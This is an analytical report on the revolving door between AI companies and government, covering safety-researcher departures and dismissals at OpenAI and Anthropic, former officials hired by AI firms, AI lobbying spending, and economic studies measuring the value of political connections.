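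Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The company replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose what the three had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

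The former employees have been more specific. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he says that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that Wang had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been discussing with people at other companies how to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow a model's reasoning and notice problems. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers throughout.

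Balesni's explanation and OpenAI's can be reconciled, because an employee who works with outside evaluators has to handle sensitive information, and one conversation could be both good safety work and a breach of policy. Knowing how OpenAI treats similar breaches elsewhere would help settle the dispute. If it would fire an engineer who told a chip supplier too much, it cares about secrecy in general, but if it would only give the engineer a warning, safety staff faced a harsher rule. Nobody outside the company has the cases to compare. Wang's account fits Balesni's explanation less well than Korbak's does, since the reason she reports had nothing to do with outside safety groups, although a company can give one reason and have another.

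Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. So far it has not ended that work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The assessors may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements are evidence that OpenAI did not want to be rid of METR. They are weaker evidence against the other fear in the letter, that employees would become afraid to talk freely with people like METR's staff.

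In early October David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety team, criticised the company in an essay about his resignation. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes him as praising his former colleagues but saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson wants frontier companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. His complaint is about how OpenAI organises its work, and it could be true even if everyone there cared a great deal about safety.

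### Fellowships in Washington

Irving described joining the government as a bet that he would enjoy the work. Fellowships make such a move less risky by paying specialists to work in government offices for a limited time, often a year. TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016, with money from several foundations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people who know about AI and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

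In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, including some in Senate offices working on AI law. Critics told Bordelon that the funder's network was drawing Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that the rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would suit large companies that could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy had ties to such companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

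In its defence, Horizon says that it is nonpartisan and that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Congress has few technical experts of its own and has long hosted privately funded fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship there since 1973, and Politico itself reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the association.

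The defence responds to the claim that a donor gives fellows orders, but a donor can have influence without doing so. If eight of ten candidates are worried about catastrophic risk, an office that chooses freely among them will probably get someone who is. This is another selection effect, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. It also differs from the usual revolving door, because a fellow may never have worked for an AI company or planned to. Fellowships funded by technology companies are more similar to the usual revolving door.

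### Those who stay, and those who join

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these moves. Coxon had worked on pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, rather than on safety. His resignation letter got more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He gave up equity to leave, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

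Hubinger did this while still working at Anthropic. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger sincerely believes the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%, and that many other colleagues there are terrified too. So you can't tell which safety researchers are worried by looking at who has resigned. Those who stay and those who leave differ mostly in whether they think their presence at the company helps.

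Benton says many safety researchers think that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in doing enormous harm if they continue. Coxon described the mood among those who stayed as something like resignation, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

In an open letter to AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged those who put safety first to leave AI companies. He accepts that people inside have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. A safety researcher with a large salary and valuable shares has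 even more reason to find arguments for staying convincing. However, Bengio has his own interest in the matter. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI intended to be safe by design, and he wrote the letter partly to recruit people for such work.

The writer Scott Alexander (2026) defends staying at AI companies in *Against SURA* (his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He would prefer a global pause in AI development but thinks people should also prepare for failing to get one. The best remaining hope might then be for the companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead of the others. They could stop just short of superintelligence, use their lead for alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, and release a system only when a less careful rival was about to catch up. If their lead were six months, the quality of their alignment teams would matter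 enormously, and those teams would be much weaker if everyone with safety concerns had resigned.

The disagreement depends on whether a resignation makes a pause any more likely, and whether a company would use its lead for safety work despite pressure from investors and a close competitor. Both are hard to know. A researcher who doubted that the company would use its lead this way would have much less reason to stay.

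Some researchers move from policy work to companies for reasons much like those Irving had for leaving one. Wang led a team at UK AISI before joining OpenAI in 2025, where she helped to lead its work on safety cases, which Irving had also worked on in government. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for misalignment, before he moved to OpenAI. People can also move more than once, as Paul Christiano did when he left OpenAI, founded a nonprofit and then joined the US AI Safety Institute. Departures get far more press than arrivals, but if departures count as a sign that a company neglects safety, arrivals should count as evidence against that.

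### Has anyone counted?

No one seems to have published a systematic dataset of safety researchers' departures from AI companies. People usually cite an estimate and a list, both from 2024 and about OpenAI.

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left within several months. He had worked with many of them and was in a good position to know. But he had also just resigned because he distrusted the company, and someone else might have counted different people as safety staff.

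The list comes from *OpenAI*, in which the blogger thezvi named seven safety researchers known to have left in about six months. He started with a list by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, added Ryan Lowe, and removed Cullen O'Keefe, whose policy and law work did not clearly count as safety. O'Keefe had left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, so the list omits one of the clearest moves from OpenAI into policy work. It also combines very different departures. Leike went to Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever founded a new AI company, and OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner.

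Neither count includes a comparison group. Suppose a hypothetical company loses 12 of its 40 safety researchers and 120 of its 400 other researchers in a year. A headline about the loss of 12 safety researchers would be accurate, but both groups would be leaving at the same rate, 30%. If the company also hired 20 safety researchers that year, the safety team would have grown from 40 to 48.

A useful dataset would cover everyone doing safety work at a company on a given date, plus a group of their colleagues in other research, and follow both groups for a few years. For each person who left, it would record whether they resigned or were dismissed, and where they went next. Researchers could reconstruct some of this from public profiles and author lists on papers, but they would miss people who never publish and would often have to guess who was fired. The companies could compile it quickly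 from their own staff records.

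## Which former officials do AI companies hire, and for what work?

The Revolving Door Project has a partial count of former officials who join AI companies. Its list of senior Biden officials in the AI industry stood at 98 on 3 August 2026, and it had found more than 100 by 12 August. OpenAI employed 22 of them, more than any other AI company, while Anthropic had 14 and Meta 9. The project also reported 3 at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and government agencies, but named only 2. It last updated the list on 16 September.

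The project is an advocacy group that wants to keep these people out of senior government jobs, so it has a reason to include borderline cases in its count. However, anyone can check the career of a person it names.

To build the list, researchers searched for former executive-branch staff who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority from people's titles and the scope of their work, and confirmed careers from professional biographies and government records. This method works best for people who advertise their time in government, as someone selling to government would. An engineer who tested models at the US AI Safety Institute and now tests them for a company has less reason to mention the government job, and may not have been senior enough to count. The list therefore probably overstates the share of former officials whose new jobs involve dealing with government.

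OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir together account for 48 people, so more than half of those on the list work elsewhere. The project's definition of an AI company includes chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups. It also includes Amazon and Meta, which were hiring well-known officials long before the AI boom. Amazon hired Jay Carney, President Obama's former press secretary, in 2015, and Meta, then called Facebook, hired Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, in 2018. Some of the Biden officials at these two companies might have gone there even without the AI boom.

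The list includes no comparison with other industries and doesn't adjust for company size. Meta has many times as many employees as OpenAI, so the nine Biden officials at Meta are a much smaller share of its staff than the 22 at OpenAI.

The list also covers only one administration. The Revolving Door Project covers people close to Trump, including Dean Ball, in a separate series, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Someone who saw only the Biden list might think that AI companies hired only Democrats. In 2026, up to October, Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials and OpenAI at least three, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, joined OpenAI in November. These numbers are far below 22 and 14, but Trump is still in office and most of his officials still have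 their jobs, so a fair comparison would have to wait until they leave.

### Sorting the hires by work

The table groups 24 people by the work that the companies gave them. It includes some who never served under Biden or Trump.

| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security and sales to government | Katrina Mulligan, Sasha Baker, Thomas Lind, Dan Driscoll | Tarun Chhabra, Joel Meyer | Thomas Puppi, Jared Lang (both Palantir) |
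| Public policy | Ann O'Leary, Jessica Schumer, Dean Ball | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Molly Montgomery, Alicia Romano (both Meta) |
| Boards and advisory roles | Paul Nakasone | Chris Liddell, Rishi Sunak, Roy Blunt, David Cohen | |
| The company's own security | Aristedes Mahairas | | |
| Other work | Aaron Chatterji (economics) | Elizabeth Kelly (beneficial deployments), Sihao Huang (computing strategy) | Steven Schram (child safety, Meta) |

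Fourteen of the 24 former officials work on national security, government sales or public policy. This suggests that the companies mostly want former officials for their knowledge of government or their contacts there. But the true share in these jobs is probably lower, because journalists and watchdog groups are more likely to write about people who take them than about former officials who take jobs such as running payroll.

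None of the 24 has a job testing models for dangerous abilities. Few senior officials could do such a job, since most are lawyers, diplomats or policy advisers. CAISI, where many of the government's testers work, is a very small office, and the companies get most of their safety researchers from universities and from each other. Jasmine Wang did go from UK AISI to safety work at OpenAI, but she would not appear on a list of senior American officials. The posts in the table are evidence of what companies want from former officials, but much weaker evidence that the companies care more about influence than safety.

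### National security

Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told 财联社 that frontier AI companies know the Trump administration can affect their business in many ways. It can choose whether to buy from them, restrict their exports, or declare them a risk to the government's supply chain. The Pentagon declared Anthropic such a risk in 2026, after a dispute over acceptable military uses of its models. Nie Duncan thinks the companies learned from this that good relations with the White House are worth having.

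AI companies hire some former national security officials for jobs related to sales. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's partnerships with national security agencies, used to be a senior Pentagon official for special operations. Joel Meyer held several leadership posts at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force, and now heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Jared Lang, a former Homeland Security policy adviser, is a deployment strategist at Palantir, a job that involves helping customers use its software.

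Sasha Baker's work is harder to classify. Baker served at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy, and now works on national security policy at OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project suggests that hiring Baker and Mulligan could help OpenAI win defence contracts. The link to contracts is clearer in Mulligan's case, but policy also affects sales, because a company's rules on military use determine what it can sell to an army. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over such rules.

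Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and two of his colleagues from the National Security Council, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. A Daily Beast article that notes Chhabra's White House role presents Anthropic as a home for Biden staff who want to keep fighting Trump. Chhabra's former office dealt with export controls on advanced chips, and Anthropic now lobbies on those controls. His knowledge of the subject would be useful under any president, but most of his contacts in the White House left when Biden did.

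Sihao Huang led the AI team at Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he coordinated work on national security and semiconductors, and joined Anthropic in September 2026 as head of frontier compute strategy. AI companies need enormous numbers of chips, so they have good reasons to hire someone who understands them. But Huang's government contacts are also recent, and his former colleagues still help decide who may buy and sell those chips. Thomas Lind, who worked on AI policy for the national cyber director, made a similar move to OpenAI's national security policy team, where he handles cybersecurity and strategic risk.

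OpenAI has also hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, who both came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises American chip making. Dwyer had directed the work of putting together a $39 billion investment portfolio there.

### Protecting the company from spies

AI companies hire some former officials to protect them from espionage by foreign governments. Aristedes Mahairas spent nearly 24 years at the FBI before OpenAI made him its global head of corporate security in August 2025. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays these details from a Financial Times investigation.

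The companies have reason to worry about security. Someone planted a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and would probably keep doing so. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treated protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance".

The usual complaints about the revolving door don't fit these security hires well. A former FBI agent who checks job applicants for links to foreign intelligence isn't asking anyone in government for favours, and the public would also be harmed if a hostile state stole a dangerous model. But the government loses an experienced agent, and some of the people who catch spies for OpenAI might otherwise be doing that work for the public.

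### Boards and advisers

OpenAI also cited security when it appointed former NSA director Paul Nakasone to its board. It said his cybersecurity experience would help guide the company towards its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Nakasone joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that often criticises American military policy, saw the committee as an attempt to restore the company's reputation after several senior people had left over safety. It argued that OpenAI should not use worries about safety to push through the appointment of a former NSA director.

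Both explanations can be true. A former NSA director knows a great deal about how governments steal secrets, and having him on a committee also reassures people. The recent espionage cases make OpenAI's explanation seem more plausible than it did in 2024, when many people thought of the company mainly as the maker of a chatbot.

Chris Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, had been deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Anthropic (2026) put his business career first in its announcement. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, International Paper and General Motors, and he held that post at General Motors when it returned to the stock market in 2010. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and a company preparing for that would want someone with his experience on its board even without the connection to Trump. The connection probably helped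 too, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that year.

In 2025 Anthropic also created a national security advisory council. Its members include Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden. Like Sunak, they can only advise. Paul Christiano, who has worked at CAISI, has a stronger position at OpenAI as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its committee on safety and security across the company.

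### Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly's move is probably the best-known case of a government tester joining a company that the government tests. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which made the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic hired her in 2025. From these facts alone, most people would probably guess that she works on safety tests or handles relations with Washington.

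Elizabeth Kelly is Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile by Concordia, a nonprofit that holds conferences for governments and businesses. Concordia describes the job in broad terms, as working to ensure that AI benefits all humanity. In practice, her team helps nonprofits, schools and health organisations use the company's AI, Claude.

Kelly's earlier career helps explain the choice. She is a lawyer who had advised Biden on economic policy and played a leading role in his administration's domestic AI policy. Before that, she helped build United Income, a financial start-up, and became senior vice president of growth at Capital One Investing after Capital One bought the company. Growth executives try to get more people to use a product, which is also much of what Beneficial Deployments does. Kelly was never a technical tester, so a job on a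 testing team would have left most of her skills unused.

A more suspicious explanation is that Anthropic wanted her knowledge of the government's testers and gave her a harmless title. Her colleagues could informally ask her how a testing agency makes its decisions. But if Anthropic had mainly wanted contacts, early 2025 was a poor time to hire her, because Trump had just taken office and her political allies were leaving, and it would have been odd to put her on a team that has little to do with the agency. Evidence that she took part in Anthropic's dealings with CAISI would make this explanation much more plausible.

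Kelly and Mulligan both belong on a list of former officials at AI companies, but only Mulligan's job is entirely about dealing with government.

### Dean Ball

Dean Ball wrote in detail about AI regulation before he joined OpenAI. His April 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), proposed that government authorise and supervise private bodies to oversee AI companies. Companies could choose whether to join. The private body would check that a participating company met a high standard of care, and in return the company would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified company's model to write a computer virus, the victims could generally not make the company pay for the damage.

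Ball wanted several private bodies to compete, so that different methods of oversight could be tested and compared, with safeguards to stop the bodies from competing by being lenient. He thought a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also argued for overseeing whole companies rather than particular models, because a rule written for today's most capable models soon applies to ordinary ones made by small firms. This oversight would also cover models that a company uses internally and has not released.

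He then worked at the White House, where he was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures.

A voluntary scheme that protected OpenAI from lawsuits would appeal to the company. But Ball published the proposal 14 months before he announced his move, so if it helped him get the job, the company chose him for a view he already held. The protection might also help OpenAI less than it first appears, because several lawsuits accuse the company of making a defective product that encouraged users to kill themselves, and these concern harm to users rather than misuse by them.

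AI companies would be less likely to welcome other parts of the proposal, since they have much more freedom if nobody outside can inspect the models they use internally. Ball has become more worried about such models since 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, the notes and transcript of a podcast interview, he expects the most important decisions to come increasingly before public release, when companies use new models to speed up their own research. Rules that apply only on release would come too late to affect those decisions.

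People disagree about why OpenAI wanted Ball. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) pointed out that the company hired an insider in the same month the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over export rules. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and Ball's boss, told Axios that Ball would "pressure-test and shape our thinking" and that Ball and OpenAI would not always agree.

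Ball's duties fit Kwon's explanation better. A separate group under Chris Lehane does OpenAI's lobbying, while Ball's team works with technical staff and tries to look six to twelve months ahead. Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* in August that the team wanted to know how a free society could protect people's rights once AI was very powerful, which would be an unusual subject for a team meant to win favours in Washington. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and workers to tax, and Ball fears that a state with AI might need neither.

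He would also have been an awkward choice if OpenAI wanted favours from the administration. In the interview he complained that it had imposed export controls on AI models with about 90 minutes' notice, and said he would have resigned from it over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But he knows how the White House makes decisions, and that helps OpenAI whether or not officials like him.

Ball said he joined because he could not think clearly about AI companies as new centres of power without working inside one. Miles Brundage had come to nearly the opposite view when he left OpenAI in 2024. They may differ because they study different subjects. An outsider can study what companies release much more easily than how a company uses a model that nobody outside has seen.

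Brundage also found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, whereas Ball has kept the right to publish his own opinions. *That Untravell'd World* (Ball, 2026) says that he would remain a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The company did not ask to review his podcast interview. These are good signs of independence, but they are more useful to readers who remember that the company pays his salary, particularly when he writes under the think tank's name.

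### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Cuéllar advised California's government on AI rules, then helped oversee an AI company, and later went to work for it. He was a justice of California's Supreme Court, served in three presidential administrations and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He also co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group, which Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on regulating the most capable models. Its 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and later that year California passed a law requiring them to do so.

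In January 2026 Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the company's board and is intended to keep Anthropic to its public purpose when profit might conflict with it. Later that year he left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she could think of no one better prepared than Cuéllar "to partner with governments, civil society, and community groups". Cuéllar said that democracies should set the terms on which AI develops and that there was no more consequential place to work on this than Anthropic. Nie Duncan gives a similar reason for other officials' moves. She thinks that people who want to shape how society governs AI can often do more from inside the companies, and that many also see the coming stock-market listings as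 a chance to take part in history. People who join before a listing may also get shares, which makes it harder to tell whether they moved for idealistic reasons.

Cuéllar's job as a trustee was to help choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's executives, and he now works for those executives. Trustees who hope for such a job might be reluctant to back a director who would make trouble for management. This is the rent-seeking explanation with the trust in place of the regulator. No evidence suggests that Cuéllar did this, and he was a trustee for less than a year. But his successors now know that serving on the trust can lead to a senior post at the company. Anthropic could remove the temptation by making trustees wait a year or two before joining its staff.

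The working group is less of a problem because at least six months passed between its report and his first post at Anthropic. He was leading Carnegie at the time and had no power to make rules, and the state's legislators decided what to do with the group's advice.

### State politics

Cuéllar's work in California reflects the importance of states in AI policy, which a list of federal officials cannot show. States have passed many of America's AI laws because Congress has passed so few. Curi reports that Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, calls his strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar rules adopted by several large states become a national standard without a vote in Congress. OpenAI has already influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York.

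This makes people who know state governments, such as Newsom's former chief of staff O'Leary, valuable. When OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer to cover the Northeast, it also hired Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, to cover the Southeast. He came directly from Meta, so a count of only direct moves from government would miss him.

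The nine former Biden administration officials at Meta all came from the State Department or the White House. Molly Montgomery, a director of public policy at Meta, had been a deputy assistant secretary for European affairs. Meta has had years of trouble with European regulators, so it may especially value knowledge of the EU.

### Hiring and lobbying

AI companies' lobbying has grown along with their hiring. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying of all kinds in the first three months of 2026, according to the reform group Issue One (Fortune, 2026).

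Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. These totals probably include the payments to outside lobbying firms that the Revolving Door Project lists, $1.54 million by Anthropic and $660,000 by OpenAI, because companies normally count such payments in the totals they report.

Anthropic's lobbying included work on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying spending totals don't distinguish between efforts to tighten rules and efforts to weaken them.

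Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the companies with more former Biden officials spend less on lobbying. Meta has the fewest of these officials, but Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, against $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. One might expect the opposite if companies hired former officials mainly to lobby. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but timing may explain the difference. Meta already had a large lobbying operation when Biden left office, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still building theirs in 2025, when many experienced Democrats needed jobs.

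A company's spending on lobbying, like the number of former officials on its staff, can grow simply because the company does. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, about four and a half times the $360,000 it spent a year earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. If revenue kept to that pace, lobbying took a smaller share of it than before. In the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than the chip maker Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Despite the headline, OpenAI spent slightly less than Nvidia.

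These sums are tiny for such companies. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. A year of lobbying at its 2026 rate would cost about $1 for every $7,700 of that, and ten times as much lobbying would cost about $1 for every $770.

Lobbying disclosures also leave out much of the money that companies and their leaders spend on politics. OpenAI executives helped found and fund Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. That donation was more than five times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

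## What is a former official worth to a company?

AI companies do not say what they expect to gain from hiring a former official, but economists have estimated the value of such hires in other industries from lobbying fees, share prices and government contracts. A company might pay a lot for either skill or contacts, and the amount doesn't show which. The most useful evidence comes from people who suddenly lose their contacts but keep their knowledge.

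### Lobbyists who lose their senator

A Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist knows how Congress works and has a former boss who will probably take their calls. When that senator retires or loses an election, the contact immediately becomes much less useful, but the lobbyist still knows as much about Congress as before. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used such departures to measure what the contact had been worth.

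American lobbying firms must report what each client pays them and which lobbyists worked for that client. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues matched the reports from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked for which member of Congress. They compared lobbyists whose former boss left office with those whose former boss, in the same party and chamber, stayed. In their data, 88 lobbyists had worked for a senator who left office.

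When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had been that senator's aides fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Revenue here means client fees, not salary, and includes the whole fee even when several lobbyists share a client. It had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20% down three years later.

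The loss also depended on how powerful the senator had been. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for those whose senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee. Both committees deal with the budget. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither had no detectable loss. This is strong evidence that clients were paying for access to powerful people.

The 24% figure probably understates the full value of a lobbyist's contacts, because someone who loses one senator still knows other senators and their staff. But it can also include the value of knowledge, since knowing which arguments persuade a particular senator is no longer useful once that senator leaves. The study covers only congressional aides and doesn't show whether clients got better laws for their money. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say that former agency staff may rely less on contacts and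 more on expertise, which matters for AI because many of the officials who join AI companies come from agencies or the White House.

### Do lobbyists follow subjects or politicians?

Suppose a health care lobbyist is close to a member of Congress who moves from a health committee to a defence committee. A lobbyist who mainly sells expertise should keep working on health care, while one who mainly sells access should start working on defence. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, looked for such changes of issue among about 37,000 federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008.

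One study found that when a politician changed committees, lobbyists connected to that politician were 17% to 77% more likely than other lobbyists to take up the politician's new subjects, depending on the statistical controls. Lobbyists from the opposite party did not follow the politician to the new subjects.

But expertise also mattered. Politicians can learn more from lobbyists with opposite biases than from allies alone, because neither side can exaggerate as safely. If politicians want information, they should be more willing to deal with the other party's lobbyists when those lobbyists are specialists. About 26% of the specialists connected to a typical politician came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. This difference would be hard to explain if lobbyists only traded favours.

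Bertrand and colleagues also found that clients paid 8 to 10% more when the lobbying team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5% more when it included a relevant specialist. When they compared individual lobbyists across different teams, specialists earned no premium. White House experience carried a premium of 12 to 15%, even after the researchers accounted for lobbyists' measured connections to members of Congress.

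Fees also changed with the party in power. Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30% more revenue than Democratic lobbyists in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. By contrast, specialists did not earn more when there was more lobbying work on their subject, because non-specialists took the extra work.

The fees reflect how scarce an asset is, so an essential asset can still be cheap. A drug company needs someone who understands drug patents, for example, but it may already employ fifty such people and know nobody who can get a meeting with the committee's chair.

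The study's weak point is how it measures connections and expertise. Bertrand and colleagues count a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist has donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, which is too little to buy a valuable relationship, so they reasonably take donations as a sign of relationships that already exist. But a donor may know a politician much less well than a former aide does. They define a specialist as someone who lobbies on a narrow range of subjects, which is very different from being able to do the technical work.

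### How an event study works

Large companies often employ their own lobbyists, who have no client fees to measure, so researchers can use share prices instead. If investors think a new hire will raise a company's profits, its share price should rise when they hear the news. An event study tries to separate this rise from the effects of everything else that moves the price.

Researchers first use earlier trading days to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market. They then apply two formulas to the day of the announcement:

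predicted return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Here a is the shares' usual daily drift, and b is how much they usually move when the market moves by 1%.

In an invented example, a defence company announces that a former Pentagon official will join its board. On average, its shares stay flat when the market is flat and move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day of the announcement the market rises 0.5%, so the predicted return is 0.6%. The shares actually rise 1.4%, which leaves an abnormal return of 0.8%. If the company was worth $10 billion before the announcement, the abnormal return is worth about $80 million.

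The abnormal return for a single hire proves very little, since share prices move for many reasons. Suppose the abnormal return varies by about 3% on ordinary days. Averaging over 85 hires divides this random variation by the square root of 85, or about 9.2, which leaves roughly 0.33%. An average abnormal return of 0.8% is about 2.4 times that size, which would rarely happen by chance.

Researchers also have to leave out days when the company released other important news, such as its earnings. Hires that investors expected are a harder problem. If investors thought a hire was 60% likely, the share price included 60% of its value before the announcement. Announcing a hire worth 2% of the company would then raise the price by only 0.8%.

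Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, studied executives and directors who joined Trump's first cabinet or Biden's. They used odds from prediction markets, where people bet on events, to track how likely each appointment seemed minute by minute. Share prices rose strongly for companies connected to the nominees and fell modestly for those connected to the runners-up. Most studies of the revolving door can't use this method because there are no betting markets for the jobs they cover, such as chief risk officer at a bank.

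### Former defence officials

Luechinger and Moser's *The value of the revolving door* (2014) covers people who held Defense Department posts requiring Senate confirmation under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama. Their 2012 working paper gives results for 85 cases in which a company hired someone who had left such a post and 85 in which someone from a company was appointed to one.

Luechinger and Moser found that when a company hired a former official, its shares had an average abnormal return of 0.79% on the day of the announcement and 1.05% over two days. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result met only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance and became weaker when they removed the most extreme cases. They found no sign that hiring the most senior former officials raised share prices more than hiring others.

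Share prices rose more for moves in the opposite direction. When someone from a company joined the Pentagon, the company's shares rose by 0.82%, or by 1.20% if the appointment was less expected. The 1.20% is the fairer comparison with the 0.79% for hires, because hardly anyone expected the hires. Investors therefore seem to have valued having someone from the company in office somewhat more than having a former official on staff.

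This also helps to separate the value of contacts from the value of knowledge. A company that loses an executive to the Pentagon loses that person's skills, so greater expertise at the company can't explain why its shares rise. The rise also remained when Luechinger and Moser compared the company with the rest of its industry. Investors apparently expected that company in particular to benefit, beyond any gain to all defence companies from having someone in charge who understood them.

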